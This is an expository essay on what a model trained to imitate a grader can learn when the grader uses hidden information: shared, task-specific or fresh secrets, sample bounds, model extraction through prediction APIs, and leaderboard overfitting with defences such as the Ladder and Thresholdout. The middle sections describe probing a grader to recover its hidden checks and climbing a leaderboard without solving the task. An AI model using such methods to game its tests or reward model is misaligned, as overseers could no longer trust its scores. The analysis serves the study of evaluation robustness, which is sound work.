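# Fixed and per-instance hidden information in graders: what an imitator can and cannot learn

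## Graders, their secrets and the models that imitate them

A grader is a person, program or model that examines a piece of work and returns a verdict, such as pass or fail. Graders often rely on information that other people never see, such as an examiner's answer key or the opinions a peer reviewer has formed over years of reading. Machine-learning researchers now train models on graders' past verdicts to predict new ones. How well such a model can do depends on the hidden information, particularly on how many verdicts share the same piece of it. If a grader uses one answer key for every verdict, a model can gradually infer the key, but if the grader makes up a new key each time, some of its verdicts stay unpredictable however many old ones the model has studied.

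Programming assignments are an everyday example of grading with hidden information. In an exercise from *Customizing how the student version of an assignment looks*, part of the documentation for the grading tool nbgrader, students write a function called squares. The instructor writes two tests. Students can read the first, which requires squares(1) to return [1]. The second requires squares(2) to return [1, 4], and nbgrader removes it from the students' copy. A function that always returns [1] passes the first test and fails the second. The student may not notice the failure. In Otter-Grader, a similar tool, someone who fails only hidden tests sees a box reading "All tests passed", according to its *Grading on Gradescope* page. The grading platform Gradescope also has a setting, described in its *Autograder Specifications*, under which students never see the hidden test or their total score.

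In this case, the grader is the program that runs the tests, and the submission is the student's code together with the exercise it answers. The secret is the hidden test, since it affects the verdict and outsiders never see it. Suppose a teaching assistant who has never seen the hidden test trains a model, called an imitator, on a thousand old submissions and their marks to predict the mark of the next submission.

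Squares are easy for the imitator, since anyone can guess from the function's name and the visible test what the hidden test checks. But an instructor could hide a test that nobody would guess, such as one that requires a particular error message for negative numbers. The old marks would then be the imitator's only evidence of what that test checks.

### Why people imitate graders

People mostly imitate a grader because the real one is slow, expensive or unavailable. The best-known imitators are reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model towards answers that people prefer, but doing this directly would require people to rate a great many answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers instead train a second model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use it to supply the reward.

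*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets out the usual method, which assumes that each answer has a true reward and that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of a minus the reward of b. If d is 1, people choose a about 73% of the time. In the terms used here, the submission is the prompt with both answers, and the verdict is the person's choice.

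Imitators also help to pick the best of several attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model on attempts by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run software by themselves. Each attempt was labeled by whether it had passed its tests. They then had an agent try each of 500 real programming tasks 32 times and kept the attempt that the imitator scored highest. The share of solved tasks rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for one agent and from 67.0% to 74.6% for a stronger one. Shum and colleagues explain that running tests cannot always replace the imitator, because good tests often do not exist and those taken from public code repositories are sometimes overly specific or unrelated to the problem. A bare pass or fail also gives no way to rank two attempts that both pass.

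A third use is forecasting, which tests how predictable the grader is. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given only the anonymized paper. They wanted to measure how much of the decision depends on the paper itself rather than on things like which reviewers it happened to get.

### Verdicts, secrets and errors

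Write x for the submission, z for the secret and y for the verdict, with y = 1 for a pass and y = 0 for a fail. The grader applies some rule g to the first two:

y = g(x, z)

The imitator receives pairs (x, y) from past gradings, but never z, and has to predict the new y from a new x alone. *Imitation Privacy* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies much the same situation from the perspective of a company that sells access to a model and does not want customers to copy it. The paper notes that the copier's target is typically a single fixed function, which the copier can approximate well under mild conditions, given enough pairs of queries and responses. A grader with an unchanging z is such a function. If z changes between gradings, the same x can pass one time and fail another, so there is no single function of x to copy.

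An imitator's error rate, the share of new verdicts it predicts wrongly, means little without a baseline. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained an imitator on the test results of coding agents, and its error rate was 22% on software issues absent from its training data. About 66% of the agents' attempts at those issues passed, so always predicting "pass" would have given an error rate of 34%. On one of the three collections of issues that supplied the test set, the imitator did worse than this rule, with an error rate of 38% against 32%. That may be partly because most of its training used equal numbers of passes and fails.

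Some of an imitator's errors no learner could avoid. Let η(x), the pass probability, be the chance that submission x passes, averaged over the secrets the grader might use. Take a program that mishandles one input in a hundred, and a grader that tests it on 50 inputs drawn at random. The program passes with probability 0.99 to the power 50, or about 0.61. The best available prediction is "pass", and it will be wrong 39% of the time. For a program with no faults the pass probability is 1 and the best prediction is never wrong. In general the best predictor names the likelier verdict and errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), so its error rate over all submissions is the average

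E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

Statisticians call this the Bayes error, but here we use the plainer name "irreducible error". *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) develops ways to estimate it. The error is irreducible only given what the imitator sees. Someone who could read z as well as x would make no errors, and even a fuller view of x can help. Konan and colleagues' models did better with images of a paper's pages than with its extracted text, which leaves out the figures.

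Real imitators err more often than this minimum. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) splits the excess into two parts. Estimation error comes from having too little data to find the best predictor the learner can represent. Approximation error arises when the learner cannot represent the best possible predictor. Shum and colleagues' results show estimation error shrinking with more data. The gap between their imitator's stated confidence and how often it was right was seven times larger after 500 training examples than after 100,000. However, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) recounts that for any learning method, there is some problem on which its error approaches the minimum arbitrarily slowly as data increases.

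Konan and colleagues give enough figures to split a real error rate roughly into reducible and irreducible parts. They started from experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees judged the same papers, and inferred a spread of acceptance probabilities from how often the committees disagreed. They estimate that a perfect predictor would be right 80.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Their best model was right 68% of the time on papers from another conference, ICLR. About 20 of its 32 points of error would therefore be irreducible, and the other 12 reducible. Lack of data looks a likelier cause of those 12 points than a weak learner, because training on more papers helped, while a model with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion. But Konan and colleagues stress that the 80.2% is a loose estimate from a different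 conference, so the true split could be quite different.

### The smallest example

A grader with a single bit of each kind illustrates the difference between a fixed secret and one that changes with each instance. Let x and z each be 0 or 1, and let the verdict be their exclusive-or, x ⊕ z, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match.

| Submission x | Secret z | Verdict y |
|---|---|---|
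| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that a fair coin toss sets z once, and the grader keeps that z forever. Before seeing any examples, the imitator can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. Then it sees one labelled example, say x = 1 with verdict 0. Only the last row of the table fits, so z is 1. From then on the imitator predicts 1 when x = 0 and 0 when x = 1, and it is never wrong. If it predicts 100 verdicts in a row and learns each one after predicting it, it makes half an error on average, all from the first prediction. That half is estimation error. The irreducible error is zero, because with z fixed each submission always gets the same verdict.

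Now suppose someone tosses the coin again before every grading. An imitator that has seen a million examples must predict the verdict on a new x. Any prediction is right for exactly one of the two values of z, and the new toss gives that value half the time, independently of x and all earlier tosses. The error rate is therefore one half, the same as with no examples. A model large enough to memorise all million verdicts would do no better, and telling it that the rule is exclusive-or would not help either, because the new toss is in none of its data.

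This second grader is a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key bit to encipher one message bit and never reuses it. Here x is the message, z the key and y the enciphered text. In the classic analysis, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon (1949) calls secrecy perfect when an enemy who intercepts the enciphered text still assigns each possible message the same probability as before the interception. For a continuing stream of messages, perfect secrecy requires the sender to produce new key at least as fast as the messages come. The enemy sees y and wants x, while an imitator sees x and wants y, but this difference doesn't matter with exclusive-or and a fair coin because neither bit carries any information about the other.

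Reusing a key undoes the protection. Shannon shows that when the key is finite, the number of possible messages usually falls to one as the enemy intercepts more text. For a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, about 30 letters of English are enough. That enemy has only the enciphered text and general knowledge of English. An imitator has an easier task because it sees each submission with its verdict, and in the one-bit case a single pair reveals the key.

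Exclusive-or is an extreme case. Most graders' verdicts depend heavily on the submission and only somewhat on the secret. If the coin is loaded so that z is 1 in one grading out of ten, the imitator can predict y = x and be wrong 10% of the time. It cannot do better, but a 10% error rate may be low enough.

### Shared, task-specific and fresh secrets

Real graders don't exactly match either of these two coins, but three terms cover most of them. A shared secret is hidden information that the grader uses every time it grades. *ActReview* (2026), a project that trains models to write peer reviews, tested a judge that used one fixed rubric for every paper. That rubric is a shared secret if an imitator of the judge cannot see it.

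A task-specific secret belongs to one task and stays the same whenever the grader marks that task. For example, every student in the course faces the same hidden test for squares, which has no bearing on the next exercise. The training method in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses secrets of this kind. Each question comes with a source passage, a reference solution or something similar, which the judge sees but the model answering the question does not.

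A fresh secret is new for each grading. *Random Input and Automated Output Generation in Submitty* (Maicus, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a course grader that can generate its test inputs at random, so that students cannot pass by hard-coding the expected answers. If the grader draws new inputs every time it runs, the secret is fresh. Hypothesis, a testing library, also generates inputs at random, and its *Reproducing failures* explains how to fix the seed, the number from which the random choices start. With a fixed seed, the library makes the same choices on every run, so this one setting can turn a fresh secret into one that repeats.

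Researchers often call hidden information "per-instance", which can mean either of the last two kinds, task-specific or fresh. *ActReview* contrasts its fixed rubric with an "instance-specific" one, where an instance is a task. The judge gets one frozen rubric for each task and scores several sampled answers against it, so the secret is task-specific. For Ushio and colleagues, an instance is a single input, such as a photograph, and they discuss a dataset in which about 50 people labelled each photograph. What those people privately know or assume changes from one labelling to the next even though the photograph stays the same, so this hidden information is fresh.

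Suppose the one-bit grader marks eight submissions for each task, and the imitator learns each verdict after predicting it. If the coin is tossed once per task, the imitator is wrong half the time on the first submission and never on the other seven, for an error rate of 1 in 16. If the coin is tossed for every grading, the error rate is 1 in 2. The difference is due entirely to recurrence, the return of the same secret in later gradings. On a task the grader has never marked before, the imitator is wrong half the time in both cases.

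## A secret shared by every grading

An imitator can uncover a shared one-bit secret from a single verdict. The number of verdicts needed grows only in proportion to the secret's length in bits.

### Working out a hidden checklist

Suppose a programming course publishes 40 checks that its grader might apply, such as "handles an empty list" or "finishes within one second". The grader applies the same secret subset of them to every submission, and a submission passes if it satisfies every check in that subset. The imitator has old submissions with their pass or fail results, and it can run all 40 checks on each one.

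The imitator can find the list by elimination. It starts by assuming that the grader applies all 40 checks. Whenever the grader accepts a submission, the imitator deletes every check the submission failed, because the grader rejects any submission that fails a check on the list. It then predicts "pass" for a new submission only if it satisfies all the remaining checks. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) gives this as the standard method for learning rules of this form. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes a version for rules that can also require a submission to lack some feature.

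For example, a smaller grader might apply only A and C out of five possible checks, A to E. The grader accepts the first submission, which fails B and D, so the imitator deletes those two checks and keeps A, C and E. The grader rejects the second submission, and the imitator changes nothing. The grader accepts the third, which fails D and E, so the imitator deletes E and is left with the exact list, A and C.

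Elimination never deletes a check that the grader applies, so the remaining checks always include the true list, and a prediction of "pass" is always right. The imitator is wrong only when it predicts "fail" for work that passes. It predicted "fail" because the work failed at least one remaining check, and it deletes that check once the grader accepts the work. An imitator that learns each verdict after predicting it will therefore make at most 40 mistakes, even over a million submissions, or at most 30 if the true list has ten checks.

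### How many examples are enough

An imitator that makes at most 40 mistakes could make them at any time. Someone who trains it on old verdicts and then relies on it without further corrections needs to know how many verdicts are enough. A short calculation gives an answer.

Each check is either on the list or off it, so there are 2^40 possible lists, or about 1.1 trillion. Write |H| for this number. Call a list bad if predictions based on it would be wrong for more than a share ε of new submissions. A bad list gives the right verdict on one randomly drawn submission with probability less than 1 − ε. It gives the right verdict on m independent submissions with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad lists, so the probability that any of them fits all m verdicts is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ, the risk of failure one is willing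 to run, as long as

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any imitator whose list fits all m verdicts will be wrong on at most a share ε of new submissions. Elimination always produces such a list. Servedio gives the bound in this form, and people often call it the Occam bound, after the principle of preferring simple explanations. For an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, the numerator is 27.7 + 4.6, and dividing by 0.05 gives 647 examples, which is very few compared with a trillion possible lists.

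Cutting the risk of failure from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of examples in the bound only from 647 to 739. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% instead raises it to 3,234. Doubling the number of possible checks from 40 to 80 squares the number of possible lists, but 1,202 examples are still enough.

An imitator who already knows something about the secret needs fewer examples. If the imitator knows that the grader applies exactly three of the 40 checks, only 9,880 lists are possible, and 277 examples are enough. The same calculation applies to secrets other than checklists. A written rubric of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, takes 8,000 bits, and the bound is about 111,000 examples. If the imitator knows enough about how teachers write rubrics to rule out all but 2^1000 of the possible texts, the bound falls to about 14,000. Xian and colleagues likewise note that someone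 copying a commercial model can work more efficiently if they know its model family.

The bound holds for any mix of submissions, and for very unhelpful mixes even a cleverer learner could not do much better. Consider 40 submissions that each fail a different check and satisfy the other 39. For every pattern of passes and fails on these 40, some list produces exactly that pattern, so seeing 39 of the verdicts doesn't help predict the last. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the size of the largest set of submissions for which the possible rules can produce every combination of verdicts, and here it is 40. Servedio recounts a theorem that this dimension determines, up to constant factors, how many examples a learner needs. Ordinary submissions are often easier to learn from than the worst case, so the imitator may do well much sooner.

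### How much one verdict can reveal

A different argument shows that an imitator needs at least 40 verdicts, in the worst case, to learn the exact list. A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 39 verdicts can come out in 2^39 ways, which is only half the number of possible lists. Whatever the imitator submits, at least two lists must then lead to the same 39 verdicts, and the imitator cannot tell them apart.

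Most verdicts carry less than one bit, because the imitator can partly guess them. If 90% of submissions pass, a verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average. Finding one list among 2^40 equally likely lists then takes at least 86 verdicts, even if no verdict repeats information from earlier ones.

An imitator that can write its own submissions and have them graded can reach the minimum of 40. It submits a program that fails the first check and satisfies the rest, which the grader rejects exactly when the first check is on the list. Repeating this for each check gives the exact list after 40 verdicts, as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* explains. The 647 examples of the Occam bound guarantee only 95% accuracy, because nobody chose those submissions to be informative.

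If the imitator knows the list has only three checks, it can do better still by testing many checks at once. It submits a program that fails half of them. A rejection means this half contains at least one listed check, and a pass means all three are in the other half. Six rounds of halving are enough to isolate one check among 40, so 18 verdicts find all three. The minimum is 14, because there are 9,880 possible lists. It may be hard, though, to write a program that fails exactly the chosen checks. For example, a program that crashes when its input is an empty list will probably fail several checks together.

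### Copying a model by asking it questions

A company that sells access to a private model is also a grader with a shared secret, because the same hidden numbers determine the model's answer to every question. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how many questions it takes to copy such models in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. They trained models on public datasets and attacked them as an outsider would. Some of the attacks went through the online services of Amazon and BigML and targeted models in the researchers' own accounts.

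Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of the input by a hidden weight, adds the results and a hidden constant, and turns the sum into a probability. The services returned this probability to many decimal places. Because the formula for turning sums into probabilities is public, an attacker can run it backwards to recover the sum. Each answer gives one linear equation in the hidden numbers. A model with d features has d + 1 hidden numbers, so d + 1 suitable questions are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 questions on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Copying a somewhat larger handwritten-digit recognition model on Amazon's service took 650 questions and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

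Tramèr and colleagues then repeated the exercise with models that returned only a label, such as "yes" or "no". A label shows only which side of the model's dividing line an input is on, so the attacker has to locate the line by moving an input back and forth to find where the label flips. The average number of questions needed rose steeply.

| Model copied | Questions, with probabilities | Questions, with labels only |
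|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 | about 2,050 |
| Logistic regression, more than two classes | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

With these numbers of questions, the copies matched the originals on more than 99% of realistic test inputs. Withholding the probabilities therefore did not prevent copying, but it did multiply the number of questions needed by between 20 and 100. Probabilities rounded to four or five decimal places were as useful to the attacker as unrounded ones. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack using only labels.

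### Why detailed scores leak faster

This is partly because a detailed answer can take more values than a label. In the search for a model's dividing line, each label halves the range where the line can be, so twenty labels locate it to about one part in a million. A single probability with six decimal places can locate it just as precisely.

The checklist also illustrates a less obvious reason. Suppose each of the 40 checks has an even chance of being on the grader's list, and the imitator submits a program that fails 20 of them. The program passes only if none of those 20 is on the list, which has a probability of about one in a million. The grader will almost certainly answer "fail", and the imitator learns almost nothing. If the grader instead reports how many listed checks the program failed, the answer will usually be between 6 and 14, and it carries about 3.2 bits. If the grader names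 the listed checks that the program failed, the imitator learns the status of all 20 at once, and could learn the whole list by submitting one program that fails all 40 checks.

A pass/fail verdict is most informative when the submission could easily pass or fail. When the work is clearly good or bad, the verdict is nearly certain beforehand and reveals little. A score varies across the whole range of quality, so it can be informative even for very bad work. This is especially important for a learner that starts with no knowledge, since its first submissions will mostly be bad.

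### Leaderboards

Machine-learning competitions have dealt with this kind of leak for years. The organizer hides the correct labels for a set of test items, entrants submit guesses, and a public leaderboard shows how many guesses were right. Every score depends on the same hidden labels, so the labels are a shared secret. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe how an entrant can climb such a leaderboard without solving the problem.

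The entrant first submits many lists of random yes-or-no guesses. Each gets about half of the hidden labels right, and by luck some do slightly better. The entrant keeps the lists that scored at least half, and the final entry is their majority vote on each item. With 4,000 hidden labels, a kept list is right on about 50.6% of them on average. That is barely better than chance, but the vote combines many such small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random submissions raise the final score to about 61%. In general, the advantage over one half grows like √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden labels.

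Blum and Hardt ran this attack in a simulated competition with 12,000 items, of which only 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The public score improved steadily, but the final entry did no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000 items. The entrant had learned a good deal about the public labels but nothing that would help with new items.

The attack needs only one bit from each score, whether the list beat one half, so reporting scores less precisely is a weak defence. The competition site Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which made no difference. A better defence is to give answers that the entrant could mostly have predicted. In the Ladder, the mechanism that Blum and Hardt propose, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Random guesses seldom beat the previous best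 by that margin, so most of the attacker's submissions return a score the attacker already knew.

They count bits to prove that this works. If the margin is 0.05, an entrant can set at most about 20 new records on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the entrant's method could reconstruct the whole exchange from a note of when each record came and what it was. For 1,000 submissions, this note takes roughly 360 bits. Exact scores for 1,000 random lists would carry about 7 bits each, or 7,000 in all. With the best choice of margin, the leaderboard's error is at most about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) with a randomized version.

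### A test set that survives reuse

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied the same problem for an analyst who repeatedly checks ideas against one hidden dataset, called a holdout set, and explained why the number of bits matters so much. If a particular misleading result would have probability β for an analyst who had seen nothing computed from the holdout set, its probability is at most 2^k × β after answers that could have come out in 2^k different ways. For a submission fixed in advance and 4,000 hidden labels, the probability of a score more than five percentage points off is at most about four in a billion. After 20 one-bit answers, the limit rises to 0.4%. After 28, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

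Their remedy, called Thresholdout, lets the analyst work freely with a separate set of training data. When the analyst tests an idea, the program compares its result on the training data with its result on the holdout set. If the two are close, the program returns the training result, which the analyst could have computed anyway, so the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst cannot locate the holdout result by finding where the program switches from one kind of answer to the other.

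Dwork and colleagues tested this by generating 10,000 random features and unrelated labels. They simulated an analyst who selects the features that seem to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout set. With 500 selected features, the model appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, though no model could really do better than 50%. When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. In a second test, where 20 features carried some information, the analyst still found a good model.

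With n items in the holdout set, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, but only if the analyst's ideas fail the comparison at most about n² times. There is probably no practical method that allows many more failures. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient program can give valid answers to about n² questions if an adversary chooses each question in light of the earlier answers. Noise and thresholds can therefore slow the leak a great deal, but they can't protect the holdout set indefinitely from a determined questioner.

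Ordinary users seem much less dangerous than this adversary. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found little sign that entrants had fitted the public labels. Replacing Kaggle's scores with the Ladder's hardly changed the rankings. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) observes more generally that heavily reused benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation, that people mostly react to clear improvements over the previous best, which has much the same effect as using the Ladder.

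This explanation is less reassuring when a benchmark reports several scores at once. Suppose three models are tested in turn on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% on both, and the third 90% and 10%. Ranked by average error, only the second improves on what came before. But the third is the best so far on the second task, so a leaderboard that shows each task would report it as progress too. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, for a fixed number of criteria, the hidden test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

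Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. Their entries were simple programs that sent each question to one of two existing models. The first programs chose between the models at random, and later ones took a majority vote among the programs that had looked promising on the leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi compared a leaderboard that revealed only new records in the overall score with one that revealed the task scores of any entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the attacker undeservedly ranked first on the reused test data in 49% of trials with the first leaderboard and 95% with the second. The experiment did not measure how often honest developers reach undeserved top rankings.

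### Where more examples do not help

This supports the view that an imitator can learn a shared secret if it sees enough examples. But the Occam bound rests on several conditions, the first being that the grader uses the same list every time. If the grader redrew its list for each grading, a check that did not matter in one grading could matter in the next, and elimination would delete checks that the imitator still needed.

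An imitator also cannot learn parts of the secret that no submission tests. Suppose every submission finishes within a second. Two lists that differ only in whether they include the time limit will then give identical verdicts, so no number of examples can separate them. Elimination keeps the time limit on its list, whether or not it belongs there. This causes no errors as long as submissions stay fast, but if a program took two seconds, the imitator would predict "fail" without any evidence for it.

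More generally, the promised accuracy applies only to submissions drawn from the same source as the examples. Suppose the grader does not apply the time limit, and one submission in a thousand is slow but otherwise good enough to pass. The chance that none of 647 examples is of this kind is 52%. In that case the imitator would wrongly keep the time limit and misgrade one submission in a thousand. If the course then switched to a slower programming language and half of the good programs took more than a second, the imitator would reject half of the good programs, even though neither its list nor the grader's had changed.

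An imitator's error rate therefore depends on the inputs it is tested on. After 1,112 questions, one of Tramèr and colleagues' copies of a neural network agreed with the original on 98.2% of realistic inputs, but on only 94.3% of inputs drawn uniformly at random from all possible ones. For some of their other models, they suggest that realistic inputs tend to lie far from the boundaries between classes, so a slightly misplaced boundary doesn't change how those inputs are classified.

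The bound also assumes that the true rule is among those the imitator considers. If the grader applies an unpublished forty-first check, no combination of the 40 published checks will match its rule exactly. The imitator may notice the problem if the grader rejects a submission that satisfies all 40. It can then consider a wider set of rules, but it will need more examples.

Even with enough examples, an imitator can learn little unless it can work out what they imply. This is easy for checklists, because elimination needs only one pass through the old verdicts. Servedio explains that for some other fixed secrets, a modest number of examples would be enough in principle, but under widely accepted assumptions no efficient learner can use them. One such secret is the key of a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from coin tosses.

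## A secret drawn anew for each grading

When a grader draws a fresh secret for each grading, old verdicts contain no information about the next secret, so even unlimited computing power would not help an imitator infer it from them. With that much power, an imitator could work out a fixed key from old verdicts, even a pseudorandom one.

### Why the errors stay

The argument has three premises. First, the same submission x can pass or fail depending on the secret z. Second, the grader draws z independently for each grading. Third, nothing the imitator sees carries information about the current z.

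Let p be the probability that a given submission passes. Neither the submission nor the past verdicts, which came from other, independent draws, change the probability of each possible z. So even for an imitator that knows exactly how the grader draws and uses its secrets, the probability of a pass is still p. Its best strategy is to predict the more likely verdict, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p).

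An imitator does no better by guessing at random than by always predicting the more likely verdict. Suppose the grader passes a submission with probability p = 0.75. An imitator that randomly predicts "pass" 75% of the time matches the grader's pass rate but is wrong 37.5% of the time, compared with 25% for one that always predicts "pass".

### A checklist redrawn for every submission

Suppose the programming course with 40 published checks changes its grader to pick 10 of them at random for each submission, and a submission passes if it satisfies all 10. A submission that fails one of the 40 checks still passes if the grader leaves that check out, which has a probability of 30/40. If it fails two, its probability of passing is 30/40 × 29/39, and so on.

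| Checks failed | Pass probability | Best prediction | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | pass | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | pass | 25% |
| 2 | 55.8% | pass | 44.2% |
| 3 | 41.1% | fail | 41.1% |
| 5 | 21.7% | fail | 21.7% |
| 10 | 3.5% | fail | 3.5% |

If the grader used one shared list of ten, an imitator that had seen no verdicts would give a submission with one failed check a 75% chance of passing. Enough verdicts would reveal whether that check was on the list, and the estimate would become 0% or 100%. If the grader redraws the list for each grading, the estimate stays at 75% however many verdicts the imitator has seen. There are about 848 million possible lists, so each draw contains nearly 30 bits of new secret. Each verdict reveals at most one bit about a list that the grader has already discarded.

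Elimination, which worked well on a shared checklist, fails here. For every check, some submission that fails it will eventually pass, so the imitator eliminates every check and predicts "pass" for everything. It should instead count the failed checks and predict "pass" when there are two or fewer.

How much this matters depends on the mix of submissions. Suppose 40% fail no checks, 30% fail one, 20% fail two and 10% fail five. Counting failed checks then gives the irreducible error rate, 18.5%, while always predicting "pass" gives 24.2%.

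The law of total variance splits the uncertainty in these verdicts into two parts. With y = 1 for a pass, y = 0 for a fail and η(x) for the pass probability of submission x,

Var(y) = Var(η(x)) + E[η(x)(1 − η(x))]

Var(η(x)) measures how much the pass probability differs between submissions, and an imitator can learn these differences. The other term measures how much the result varies when the grader marks the same submission repeatedly with new secrets. In this course, that term makes up two thirds of the total variance of about 0.183.

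The same split works in bits. Write H(y | x) for the average uncertainty about the verdict for someone who knows the submission, and H(y | x, z) for someone who also knows the secret. The information that the secret carries about the verdict, beyond what the submission already gives, is the conditional mutual information

I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

Since x and z together determine the verdict, H(y | x, z) is zero, so all the uncertainty about the verdict that remains after seeing the submission is information about z. In the example course, a verdict carries 0.80 bits before the submission is seen and 0.52 bits afterward. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a theoretical paper on measuring uncertainty, proves that the variance and entropy versions are the same identity with different measures of spread.

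### Twenty random tests

Many graders randomly choose the test inputs rather than the checks. Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a share θ of all possible inputs, and the grader runs it on 20 random inputs and passes it if every answer is right. The program passes with probability (1 − θ)^20, which is 98% at θ = 0.001, close to 50% at θ = 0.034, and less than 0.1% at θ = 0.3. The imitator can therefore predict the result with near certainty for very good and very bad programs, and its unavoidable errors are concentrated on borderline ones.

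The pass probability is between 10% and 90% for programs that fail on 0.5% to 10.9% of inputs. If the grader runs 200 tests, this range of failure rates narrows to 0.05%–1.1%. More tests per grading thus make the verdict predictable for many programs that used to be borderline, but uncertain for some that used to pass almost every time.

Whether the overall error rate falls depends on how common such programs are. If the failure rates of submitted programs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from 20 tests to 200 cuts the irreducible error from 3.2% to 0.34%. If they are instead spread evenly across orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1, so that as many programs fail on 0.1% to 1% of inputs as on 1% to 10%, the irreducible error is about 7% with either 20 or 2,000 tests.

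Suppose instead that the grader is more lenient and passes any program that gets at least 90% of the tests right. With 20 tests, the pass probability is between 10% and 90% for programs that fail on 5.6% to 24.5% of inputs. With 2,000 tests, that range of failure rates is only 9.2% to 10.9%. Extra tests narrow the range around a fixed failure rate of 10%, so the verdict becomes predictable for every program that isn't right at that boundary.

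### What the imitator can still learn

The next verdict stays uncertain, but the imitator can learn a submission's pass probability from examples because that probability is fixed. About 1,800 verdicts on submissions that fail one check would be enough to estimate their 75% pass probability to within two percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Predicting the verdict takes less precision, since the imitator only needs to know whether the pass probability is above one half. Mistakes about this are easiest to make when the probability is close to one half, where they also increase the error rate least. For example, an imitator that wrongly predicts "fail" for submissions with two failed checks raises its error rate on them from 44.2% to 55.8%.

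Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat an example that separates the two kinds of ignorance. A weather forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can put it at 20% but doubt that figure for lack of data. An imitator that has seen millions of verdicts from the redrawn checklist is like the forecaster in the first case, because it can estimate the odds that a submission will pass but can't tell whether it will.

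Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 75% of the submissions given a 75% chance do pass. Calibration alone is a weak requirement. In the example course, an imitator that gives every submission a 76% chance is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish good work from bad. A stricter measure is the squared difference between the forecast q and the verdict, which on average equals

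p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the term p(1 − p), because it comes from the fresh secret. The term (q − p)² is the forecaster's own error, which more data can bring towards zero. For a submission with p = 0.75, the correct forecast scores 0.1875 on average, and an overconfident forecast of 0.9 scores 0.21.

Learning can make an imitator both less confident and more accurate. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* describes an experiment using artificial data with known true probabilities. Neural networks trained on few examples were overconfident. With more examples, they became less certain and their forecasts moved closer to the true probabilities. Large networks trained on 200 examples could almost memorize them, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of medium-sized networks. An imitator that memorizes one lucky pass makes the same mistake by treating a 56% chance of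 passing as a certainty.

Well-calibrated forecasts are useful even when many verdicts remain unpredictable. The imitator can send borderline work to the real grader. If it sends the 20% of submissions that fail two checks, its error rate on the rest falls from 18.5% to 12.1%. Forecasts can also rank submissions better than the grader's own verdicts do. The true pass probability is always higher for a program that fails one check than for a program that fails five. Single verdicts on the two programs rank them in that order 59% of the time, tie them 36% of the time and reverse them 5% of the time.

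### Draws that are not really independent

The assumption that the grader draws each secret independently is often false for software. If the course's grader starts every run with the same random seed, it draws the same checklist of ten items each time, so elimination works again.

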